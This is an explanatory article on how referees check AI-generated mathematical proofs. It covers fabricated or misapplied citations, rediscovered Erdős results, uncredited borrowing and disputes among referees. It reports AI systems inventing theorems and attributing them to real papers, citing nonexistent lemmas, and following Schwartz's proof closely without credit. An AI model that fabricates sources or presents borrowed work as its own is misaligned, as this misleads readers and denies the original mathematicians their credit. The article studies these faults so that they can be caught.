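A proof can quote a real theorem correctly from a real book and still misuse it, either by applying it where its conditions fail or by drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. One textbook theorem is that a continuous function on an interval that includes both its endpoints has a largest value there. An author might apply it to 1/x for x between 0 and 1, leaving out x = 0, where 1/x is undefined. The conditions fail because the interval lacks an endpoint, and 1/x grows without limit near 0. Another author might apply the theorem to x² from −1 to 1, where the conditions hold, and then discuss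 "the" point where the largest value occurs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one such point, and x² reaches its largest value at both ends.

### Sources that do not contain the result

An invented source is usually the easiest fault to find. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* reports that in First Proof's February 2026 batch, at least one AI answer to a problem in algebraic topology seems to have relied on a paper that does not exist. A referee could discover this in minutes by searching for the title. Other answers to the same problem attributed nonexistent lemmas to real work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, so a referee had to open the source to discover the error.

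ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did something similar in June, when it invented a theorem essentially equivalent to Problem 4 and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*, a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three referees noticed the false attribution. An exact number like "9.1" suggests that someone has looked the result up, but it also makes the citation easier to check. The referees also had reason to be suspicious because nobody was supposed to have published an answer to the problem.

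On Problem 3, about the total of randomly kept weights, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied on nearly the same two lemmas. One compares unequal weights with equal ones, and the other estimates how often the total reaches its average when the weights are equal. Both systems presented these lemmas as results from the literature. The referees found neither lemma in the cited sources, and neither answer gave a valid derivation from those sources. The harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model, so the agreement between the two answers was not independent evidence for the lemmas.

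If the cited source does not contain the lemma, the referee has to treat the lemma as a new, unproved claim. It may be false, like the harness's comparison lemma, or extremely hard to prove, like ChatGPT's lemma, which would settle a form of Csóka's open conjecture.

A cited result may also be true but published somewhere other than the source given. On Problem 2, ChatGPT credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth construction of a Möbius band, but Sadowsky's band has only a continuous first derivative. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver published a smooth construction in 1977, so the answer needed only a corrected reference, and it passed.

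Vague references make extra work for referees even when the cited results exist. On Problem 9, ChatGPT cited a real theorem but did not correctly say where it appears in the paper, and it put other citations several sentences before or after the claims they supported. ProofCouncil listed the right works in its bibliography but never cited them in the text, and it called some results from recent papers "standard". The referees had to work out which source supported which claim.

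### Results that do not fit the proof

A cited theorem may be real but apply to different objects. Momus, for example, applied Richard Schwartz's theorem about unstretched paper bands to maps that stretch. The mismatch is harder to see when the proof and the cited paper use the same word, as in Problem 10, where Momus made up a definition of proper proximality. Comparing dates would have been enough to raise doubts there, because the cited paper appeared before anyone had defined the property for the general type of algebra in the problem. One referee thought the system had trouble identifying and accessing the right references.

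ChatGPT's answer to the same problem cited a paper for the main technical result it needed but gave no hint of how to apply it, so the referees had no explanation to check. One of ProofCouncil's citations for Problem 8 covered only a special case.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 contained a less obvious mistake. ChatGPT correctly showed that the random process in the problem has an invariant measure, or unchanging distribution. To rule out a second one, it needed roughly this fact: if the known distribution gives a set of outcomes probability zero, then wherever the process starts, it has probability zero of being in that set at a randomly chosen later time. The result ChatGPT cited for this holds only for "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions as long as the known distribution gives all of them together probability zero.

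A much simpler process shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a point moves in steps in the interval [0, 1]. It jumps from any position except 0 to a position chosen uniformly at random from the interval. If it is at 0, it stays there.

The uniform distribution is invariant. A point that starts at a uniformly random position has probability zero of starting at 0, so its position is still uniformly random after each step. The fact that ChatGPT needed holds here for almost every starting point, with 0 the only exception. But a point that starts at 0 stays there, so "always at 0" is a second invariant distribution, concentrated entirely on the exception. If the point also jumped from 0, the fact would hold for every starting point and the uniform distribution would be the only invariant one.

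ChatGPT's answer therefore assumed away the case it had to rule out, even though it called the stronger statement its "key point". A non-expert could easily have accepted the citation, because the cited result concerned the right kind of object and differed from the one needed only by the word "almost". Testing the conclusion would not have exposed the error, because the conclusion is true. ProofCouncil and the problem's contributors both proved that there is at most one invariant measure. The referees knew which version the argument needed, and all three recommended rejection.

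### Unreliable sources

A referee can't recheck the proof of every cited theorem, so the kind of source matters. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which separate AI agents write and check proofs. One attempt, made with the citation check switched off, relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. The theorem may well be true, but readers of the proof could not confirm it.

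Publication reduces this risk, but published papers contain errors too. It makes sense to spend most of the effort on sources that are both recent and essential to the argument. A textbook theorem that thousands of people have used needs less attention than a lemma from last month's preprint. The risk grows when new AI-written manuscripts cite one another, because one error can then undermine several results.

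### Citation faults in June and October

In June, referees flagged problems with references or attribution in at least 23 of the 39 answers. The table lists an answer as "missing" if it left out a relevant work and "incorrect" if a citation was wrong, did not support the claim or was made up. The figures are minimums because the tally may omit faults that the editors describe elsewhere, such as the theorem ChatGPT invented for Problem 4.

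| System | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Princeton Momus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| All answers | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 of 39 |

Momus has the fewest flags, but this doesn't mean it cited the literature well. Its answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography and only one citation, which was to the wrong paper. Two of its answers also tried to prove something false, which gave referees little reason to examine their references.

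Incorrect citations were much more common in answers that failed. At least nine of the 22 failed answers had one, compared with three of the 17 that passed. By contrast, eight of the passing answers and three of the failed ones had missing citations but no incorrect ones. An incorrect citation often hides a gap in the argument. A proof can still be correct if a citation is missing, as with the failure to credit Schwartz on Problem 2 or the logician Dan Turetsky on Problem 1, but the omission is a serious fault in a paper.

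Attribution scores looked better in October than in June. In June, at most two of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers and three of ProofCouncil's nine were not flagged for attribution. In October, four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations.

These figures are consistent with the improvement that First Proof reported, but they do not measure its size, because the problems and the grading were different. One missing reference was enough for a flag in June, while an answer with a small omission might still have counted as adequate in October. The October results show that correct proofs can have poor citations. At least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers lacked adequate citations, as did at least two of ProofCouncil's nine.

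### Why automatic checks miss bad citations

The academic harnesses in June tried to check their citations but missed many faults. Abouzaid and colleagues do not explain why, but there are several likely reasons.

A program that checks a proof's citations one at a time cannot detect missing ones, and 11 answers were flagged only for missing citations. The program also needs the text of each source. The June systems could download some papers, but many books and journal articles are not freely available. Web access alone is not enough, since GPT-6 Astra had it in October and six of its answers still fell short.

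The checker may also share the writer's weaknesses. In early versions of their harness, An and colleagues had the same model write and check proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

Some checks are also designed to find only the most obvious faults. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) instructs an AI agent to ignore theorems and to report a reference only if a web search indicates that it is probably fabricated, nonexistent or materially mismatched. This is a reasonable way to count fake references, but it would probably miss a slight overstatement of a real result, like the one in Problem 5.

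A proof can cite real papers and still be wrong. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program extracted 22 citations from them and matched 16 to papers online, and a manual check of the other six confirmed no fabrication. But all eight proofs were wrong, and each depended on at least one important claim that it did not justify. The matching was also lenient, since it accepted a paper by "J. H. Ravenel" although Ravenel's initials are D. C.

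A second program searched the same proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked an AI model whether each sentence containing one made an unjustified claim. It caught bad claims in four of the eight proofs. The ones it missed used no such phrases, and three of them applied real theorems or known results where their conditions did not hold.

An and colleagues report, without giving a number, that a "high percentage" of citations from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had some fault when no separate agent checked them.

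*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems find results that fit a proof. It took 200 places where a research paper cites an outside result and gave each system the text just before the citation. The system had to find a source and a theorem that would justify the next step, though not necessarily the ones the author had used. The best system succeeded in 14 of the 200 cases (7.0%). Systems found real statements in real sources much more often, but most of these statements did not justify the next step.

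The score was low partly because finding a suitable theorem is harder than checking one that a proof already names. All the systems also had to use the same fixed search tool instead of their own web search. Even a success did not establish that the theorem was true, because Lyu and colleagues checked only that the source supported the statement.

An and colleagues built a more thorough check. Their harness must write out every borrowed theorem in full, give its location in the source and explain why its conditions hold. A separate agent then checks that the link works, the title and authors match, the statement is at the given location, the quotation is exact and the proof applies the theorem correctly. The researchers tested the effect of this format using two problems in probability. Without it, the harness misstated a theorem in some attempts, and in others it explained a correct application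 too briefly for experts to verify easily.

With GPT-5.5 as the checker, the harness accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one in ten accepted proofs were wrong, all 17 would still be correct about 17% of the time. The result also reflects every check in the harness, so it is weak evidence about the citation check alone.

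*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives an AI reviewer instructions that address two of the June failures more directly. The reviewer must quote the hypotheses and conclusion of each cited result from a credible source, and look up what a term means instead of guessing from its name. A reviewer that followed these rules would have a good chance of noticing the word "almost" in the source for Problem 5 and the made-up definition in Problem 10. It would still need access to the sources and enough understanding to see that the differences matter.

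### Searching for theorems

If a lemma is not in the cited source, a referee may want to check whether it appears elsewhere. Ordinary search engines return whole papers, and a paper's title and abstract may not mention a technical lemma it contains.

*Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for individual statements, nearly all from arXiv papers. To test it, three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems they knew from memory. The engine listed the right theorem among its first 20 results for 45.0% of the descriptions, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. The chatbots sometimes found the right result but gave it the wrong number, which counted as a miss. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

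Even the best method missed more than half of these theorems, all of which were in the literature, so failing to find a lemma is weak evidence that nobody has proved it. When a search does find a theorem, the referee still has to read the original statement. This is because the engine compares each query with a short description that a language model wrote for the theorem, and the description may leave out the condition that decides whether the theorem applies.

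*Matlas* (2026) describes a similar search engine with 8.07 million statements from about 435,000 peer-reviewed papers and 1,900 textbooks. The search engine excludes preprints that no journal has published, so it may miss the newest results, but a referee has somewhat more reason to trust what it finds.

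## Checking whether the result was already known and who deserves credit

A referee can accept every line of a proof and still not know whether the theorem is new. Checking that requires a search of the literature. If someone proved the theorem decades ago, announcing it as a discovery takes credit that belongs to them.

The label "open" is only weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. On Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, as Feng and colleagues explain. A solution may even predate the problem, as when Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

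Some solutions are in places where few people would look. Problem 397 was essentially a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team, and a 2014 blog post contained most of the answer to Problem 659. Authors can also lose track of their own work. In *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Howlett (2026) reports that the mathematician Martin Hairer contributed a problem to First Proof's first batch after overlooking a partial proof on his website, which an internet archive had kept.

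Feng and colleagues say that human results very rarely repeat earlier work in this way. They suspect that many of these solutions are so simple that a mathematician could find one in passing and not bother to publish it. They therefore treat their count of new solutions as an upper limit. The count fell from nine to four as they and outside experts found earlier sources. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error.

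### Three rediscoveries

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" Erdős problems (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). All ten solutions were already in the literature. Bloom pointed this out within days, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing (Mentat, *The redemption proof*). Weil deleted the post.

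Olson's column accused the model of presenting other people's answers as its own. In Howlett's account, though, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT gave him a reference, and he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to search the literature, locating solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. On this account, the search succeeded, and the mistake was in the announcement, where "found" could mean either "located" or "worked out".

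Two months later, Kevin Barreto made a more explicit claim about Problem 333. The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of two members of a set B. To produce every number up to 10,000, B needs at least 141 members, because 140 numbers form only 9,870 pairs. In general, B needs a little more than √N members to produce every number up to N. Erdős asked whether far fewer than √N are enough if B only has to produce a very sparse set of numbers.

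On Christmas morning Barreto posted an AI-written proof that he believed was the first fully autonomous solution to an Erdős problem no human had solved. A few hours later another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto said it was the second time he had made this mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

The answer follows immediately from a theorem in that paper, which Erdős wrote with Newman before he posed the question. Feng and colleagues already knew this because their system, Aletheia, had found the paper in early December. They had not announced it because they were still checking their other results against the literature.

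Problem 1089 is about how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, three points can all be equally far apart but four cannot, so four points guarantee at least two different distances. Erdős asked whether the required number, divided by dⁿ⁻¹, approaches a limit as d grows.

For three distances, Aletheia's argument uses all the points with d + 1 coordinates, two of which are 1 and the rest 0. Any two of these points either share a 1 or do not, so the only distances are √2 and 2. There are d(d + 1)/2 such points, and they fit into d dimensions because their coordinates always add up to 2. By a theorem that Bannai, Bannai and Stanton published in 1983, a set in d dimensions with only two distances has at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points. Both numbers are close to d²/2 when d is large, so the limit is 1/2. The same method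 gives 1/(n − 1)! for every n ≥ 2.

The proof is correct, but DeepMind's experts discovered that a remark in a 1981 paper by the two Bannais had already answered the question. The Bannais seem not to have known that Erdős had asked it. Howlett credits Google's Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues say people found it after Aletheia had produced its own proof. Aletheia's logs contain no record of it opening the 1981 paper, though the 1983 sequel appears in them many times. The researchers think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces something from its training without acknowledging the source.

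### Borrowed ideas in the First Proof answers

A proof of a new result can also contain uncredited ideas from earlier work. Problem 2 of First Proof's June batch, on Möbius bands, had no published solution. Richard Schwartz based it on the theorem about paper bands in his 2025 article, but changed it so that no system could simply quote that theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that three systems solved it by adapting his proof.

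ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's article line by line in places and used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited older work on Möbius bands by Sadowsky and Wunderlich, but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found this "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the article only as background for the second half of its answer, although it was the first half that closely followed the article.

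These omissions can mislead readers about what the systems achieved. Before the test, Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. A reader who had never seen the article could mistake a quick adaptation for years of original work. Still, the second half of ProofCouncil's answer included an original construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees.

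The evidence of borrowing is weaker for Problem 1, in mathematical logic. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT gave similar answers, with arguments close to earlier work by Dan Turetsky, but cited neither him nor any of the papers that use his technique. A referee thought it reasonably likely that the systems had encountered his work, because the problem shares keywords with the title of one of his papers. But ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem used ideas very similar to those in the contributors' unpublished proof, so similar ideas alone don't show that a system copied them.

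### The misconduct charge of August 2026

Within days of OpenAI's release of ten results on 1 August 2026, the mathematician Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its treatment of earlier work "points to research misconduct" (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) disputes the originality of one step in OpenAI's proof of a new upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. The step applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to the special functions that mathematicians use to derive such limits. According to Miller, OpenAI presented this step as its first new idea. It had already appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, which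 OpenAI did not cite. Miller adds that a web search for the main terms had listed that paper first.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, had a different complaint. Another of the ten results shows that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. The key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI originally announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, but later changed that wording.

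A spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company planned "small updates" to the paper that week. On 16 August, Miller wrote that he himself had still not received a response.

The missing citation is a fault, and OpenAI did not dispute it in its reply. Misconduct is harder to establish. Miller told Scientific American that the company was acting deliberately, but in his own statement he also considered the possibility that OpenAI cannot trace its model's ideas to their sources, and said he would like to think this is the explanation. He stopped looking soon after reaching the second page of the document, so his example can't show how common the problem is in the rest of the release.

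OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* discusses attribution mainly as a choice between crediting a person and crediting an AI system. It argues that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would be misleading. That may be right, but it doesn't settle what credit should go to the mathematicians whose ideas the system used.

Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later raised the possibility that his private conversations with ChatGPT had also contributed. He and a colleague had discussed closely related mathematics with it in the months before the announcement, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?*. When Thom asked whether OpenAI had used those conversations, Sellke replied, "that did not happen." Thom considers the answer misleading. Notebookcheck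 reported in September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Private work is also central to the dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof shows that, according to these equations, a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published the general approach. They combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force they needed was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made the force smooth for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They used AI tools, including OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex.

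The main events took place within about three weeks:

- **15 August:** Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result. They have a Lean proof a week later.
- **1 September:** OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets its AI agents to work on all the open ones.
- **5 September:** The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof.
- **6 September:** Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI's researchers.
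- **7 and 8 September:** Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, and OpenAI publishes its own about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using a smooth force, and because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he also wrote that he was not accusing anyone and called for an independent investigation.

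OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that the rumours prompted the effort, and that the company later realised they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents different versions of the official problem, including the two that its proof settles, so the agents did not need a tip to consider an outside force. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, while its own Euler result is for the equations without one.

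OpenAI first said it was unlikely, but that it could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem...*, the company told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but the pair had worked on the project for most of a year. Neither statement gives outsiders a way to check it.

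Comparing the proofs does not settle the question either. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, said that its Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Both teams could have taken that method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and OpenAI's agents had access to a stored copy of the internet.

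Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck twice pushed to have Alpöge left off a paper about the results. Bubeck denies trying to deny Alpöge credit but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. This dispute is about how to share credit afterwards and is little evidence of where the proof came from.

There is less disagreement about the earlier work. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither of them in its main text.

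### Correct, new and credited

People often argue about these cases without separating three questions: whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new, and whether the text credits its sources.

| Result | Correct? | New? | Sources credited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Problem 333 | Yes | No, settled in 1977 | Yes, but only in the last line |
| Aletheia on Problem 1089 | Yes | No, settled in 1981 | The 1983 sequel, but not the 1981 paper |
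| UCLA harness on First Proof's Problem 2 | Yes | Unpublished, but Schwartz had a proof | No |
| OpenAI on sphere packing | Yes | Yes | Not the 2016 paper |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Unlike correctness, novelty can never be fully confirmed, because a search may miss a forgotten paper that already contains the result. A known result may also get a new proof, as when an AI system solved Problem 281 with a different argument from the one already in the literature. Authors can usually fix a missing credit by adding a citation, without changing the mathematics.

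OpenAI replied in August that it took responsibility for correctness. This did not answer Miller, who had not questioned correctness and had called the sphere-packing result deeply impressive.

### Retrieval or independent derivation

When an AI proof matches an older one, the system may have found the older proof in a search, reproduced it from training data, or derived it independently. A referee can ask for a citation without knowing which happened, since even a human author who unknowingly repeats a result should cite the original after learning of it. Knowing which happened matters for judging what the system can do and whether anyone behaved badly.

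The final text contains some clues about copying. Two people working on the same problem may well find the same main idea, especially if few approaches work, but they are unlikely to choose all the same names. Schwartz's labels are therefore better evidence of copying than the resemblance to Turetsky's methods. Even labels can coincide, since T and B are natural abbreviations for "top" and "bottom", but a coincidence is hard to believe when the unusual terms and whole passages match too. A lack of such matches is only weak evidence against copying, because AI systems can easily reword an argument.

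Mathematicians can check a system's logs to see whether it opened a source while working. According to its logs, Aletheia did not open the 2014 blog post about Problem 659, but the post was old enough to have been in the training data. The evidence against copying is stronger for Problem 935, where Aletheia used the same construction that Wouter van Doorn had posted on another problem's page on 20 November 2025. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Aletheia had not opened that page and that its base model's training data ended before the comment appeared. Aletheia therefore did not copy van Doorn, but it may have learned the idea elsewhere, since the argument is well known to experts.

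Companies could make this easier to judge by publishing complete logs and each model's training cutoff date. OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten August results, but a narration may leave out a search or a source that the original log would show. Developers could also search the training data for the suspected source, or run the model again without web access. If it succeeded again, that would rule out a lookup, but the model could still be recalling the source from its training data.

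Outsiders cannot do any of this for private conversations. An independent examiner would need the company's records of which conversations entered training and when. Even those records might not settle Buckmaster's question if the company had already removed the details that linked the data to him.

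## When referees disagree or a verdict is reversed

Experts may disagree about whether a proof is valid, even when it is short and the mathematics is familiar. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and their answers differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular step, while the others had only found nothing wrong.

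Mathematicians agree about most ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the proofs using standard methods were valid. The participants considered the two disputed arguments unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

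Mathematicians agree less about a proof's other qualities. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein had mathematicians assess a single proof and found widespread disagreement about its precision, intricacy, usefulness and beauty. Opinions about precision can affect a verdict, because a referee who finds a proof imprecise will want more detail.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. An AI system is neither, so one referee may excuse a missing step in its proof as a colleague's shortcut while another treats it as a student's mistake.

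### Company claims about First Proof's first batch

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company believed six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February OpenAI said that its attempt at Problem 2 was wrong, but that it still thought its attempts at Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were likely to be correct.

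Problem 2 asks whether a single function can work for every member of a large family of representations, which describe abstract symmetries with matrices. OpenAI first thought its proof was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the attempt. The company said it had relied on feedback from experts, but its announcement did not name them or identify the faulty step.

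Google DeepMind ran two versions of its research agent Aletheia, which used different base models. Both answered the same six of the ten FirstProof problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, collected opinions on each problem from at least two academic mathematicians, some of whom had part-time ties to Google. The experts unanimously accepted the better of the two answers to Problems 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and five of seven accepted the better answer to Problem 8.

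Google had emailed its answers and preliminary verdicts to First Proof shortly before the official solutions came out. Three of those verdicts later changed, as did OpenAI's on Problem 2:

| Answer | First verdict | Later verdict | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Problem 2 | Likely correct | Incorrect | Official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians |
| Aletheia A, Problem 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Closer reading by experts |
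| Aletheia B, Problem 7 | Probably incorrect | Correct | The first verdict was a guess |
| Aletheia A, Problem 10 | Incorrect | Correct | Miscommunication between an expert and the lead author |

The last two changes are little evidence of how well experts read proofs. Aletheia B's answer to Problem 7 arrived late, and the team had few people who could check it, so they guessed that such a complex solution was wrong. On Problem 10, the experts unanimously accepted Aletheia A's answer once the team had cleared up the misunderstanding, and they preferred its method to Aletheia B's.

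The change on Problem 8 is more worrying. All three experts had accepted Aletheia A's answer after a quick look. On closer reading, one of them found gaps, "arguably errors", in important places, and another thought the answer fell a bit short of correct. Early endorsements, even from three experts, may therefore mean only that the experts found the argument plausible.

AI checkers can miss errors in the same way. Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7 relied on the claim that if a symmetry swaps all the points of a shape in pairs, a certain number describing the shape must be even. This is guaranteed only if the shape is finite in a suitable sense, which the answer did not establish. An AI reviewer in Google's pipeline called the answer fixable and rewrote it, but human experts found the rewritten answer critically flawed. The organisers' commentary also warned against this mistake. In *Evaluating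 Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) gave the proof to three simple checking systems based on GPT-5.4 models, and all three repeatedly accepted it.

### How much detail a proof needs

February's Problem 8 concerns a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, with exactly four meeting at each corner. The question is whether such a surface can always be smoothed while keeping a geometric property of its flat faces. Aletheia B's answer rounds off the corners first, then joins the rounded pieces along the edges.

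Three outside specialists accepted this answer before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had reservations. The team asked more people and ended up with opinions from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Three of the specialists and two of the others called the proof correct, while one from each group considered it incomplete.

None of the seven experts said the argument contained an error. The objections were mainly about the joining step, which one critic called the shakiest part. Most found some passages vague and thought the solution needed revisions before publication. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over whether the answer was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's definition of correct.

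The referees would have had a clearer question under First Proof's June test for minor revisions, which is whether an expert could fill in the joining step without anyone checking the result. They might still have disagreed, but about that one repair rather than what journals usually accept.

### Whether a gap can be repaired

ProofCouncil's June answer to Problem 8 (submission 8A) had a larger gap. To extend a symmetry to a larger object, the proof needed a certain equation to describe a "flag of valuated matroids", roughly a nested sequence of combinatorial structures with numbers attached. The answer presented this as a known fact and cited two works, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The general statement is not in the literature.

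The referees thought the statement was probably true. They spent a lot of time on it and came up with some ideas for a proof, but agreed that completing one would take substantial work. This put the answer on the border between major revisions and rejection. If the statement is true, the strategy can be saved, which suggests major revisions. But until someone proves it, the strategy is "not clearly salvageable", which is how First Proof describes a rejected answer. The referees debated the two options, and the editors chose rejection.

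The time they spent shows a problem with grading an answer by how easily someone could repair it. Reading the same text, a referee who thinks of a way to prove the missing statement may recommend major revisions, while one who doesn't may recommend rejection. The better grade would then partly reflect the first referee's own mathematics.

On June's Problem 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer (submission 10C) also left out the main technical work. All three referees recommended major revisions. One placed the answer "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection" but wrote that the approach works. Another said they did not reject it because the remaining strategy was coherent. The editors may have asked for major revisions to 10C but rejected 8A because at least one referee of 10C was sure that the approach could succeed, while the referees of 8A had only a statement they believed to be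 true.

Two referees can also choose the same category while disagreeing about how easily the proof can be repaired. Both referees who recorded a recommendation on ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 asked for major revisions. One estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything. The other found a missing ingredient and confusing, unjustified calculations, and said only that there might be a path to publication.

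### Different readings of the question

February's Problem 5 asked for a definition of a "slice filtration", a way of sorting objects in topology into layers, and for a theorem about it. Aletheia B used an archaic meaning of the term. The reviewers classified the answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the rest of its mathematics, so the answer might still contain a correct proof about the older notion. Experts also said the question was ambiguous. Google's total did not change, because Aletheia A had used the modern meaning and answered correctly.

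Unstated conventions can cause similar disputes. Sun built an AI agent that splits a proof into steps, writes each one out in full and records where every fact comes from. He tested it on 21 proofs of first-batch problems, 11 labelled valid and 10 labelled flawed. The agent rejected all the flawed proofs and accepted eight of the valid ones. It failed to accept the other three, Aletheia B's answer to Problem 7 and both answers to Problem 10, because of unstated conventions.

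Problem 10 involves a "positive semidefinite" matrix, and the method in the answers requires dividing by its diagonal entries. The definition allows some of these entries to be zero. For example,

1 0
0 0

is positive semidefinite, but nobody can divide by the 0 in its lower right corner. Specialists usually assume that matrices arising in this kind of problem have only positive diagonal entries. In Problem 7, they similarly take for granted that the groups in question can be written as groups of matrices, which the general definition does not guarantee. A referee from a neighbouring field could object to either proof without misreading anything.

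Sun also labels Aletheia B's answer to Problem 8 as valid, although two of Google's seven experts considered it incomplete. His simpler AI checkers repeatedly rejected that answer, which counted against them. They may have had worse reasons than the two experts, but even if they noticed the same gap, the rejections were still scored as mistakes.

### Ways of settling a disagreement

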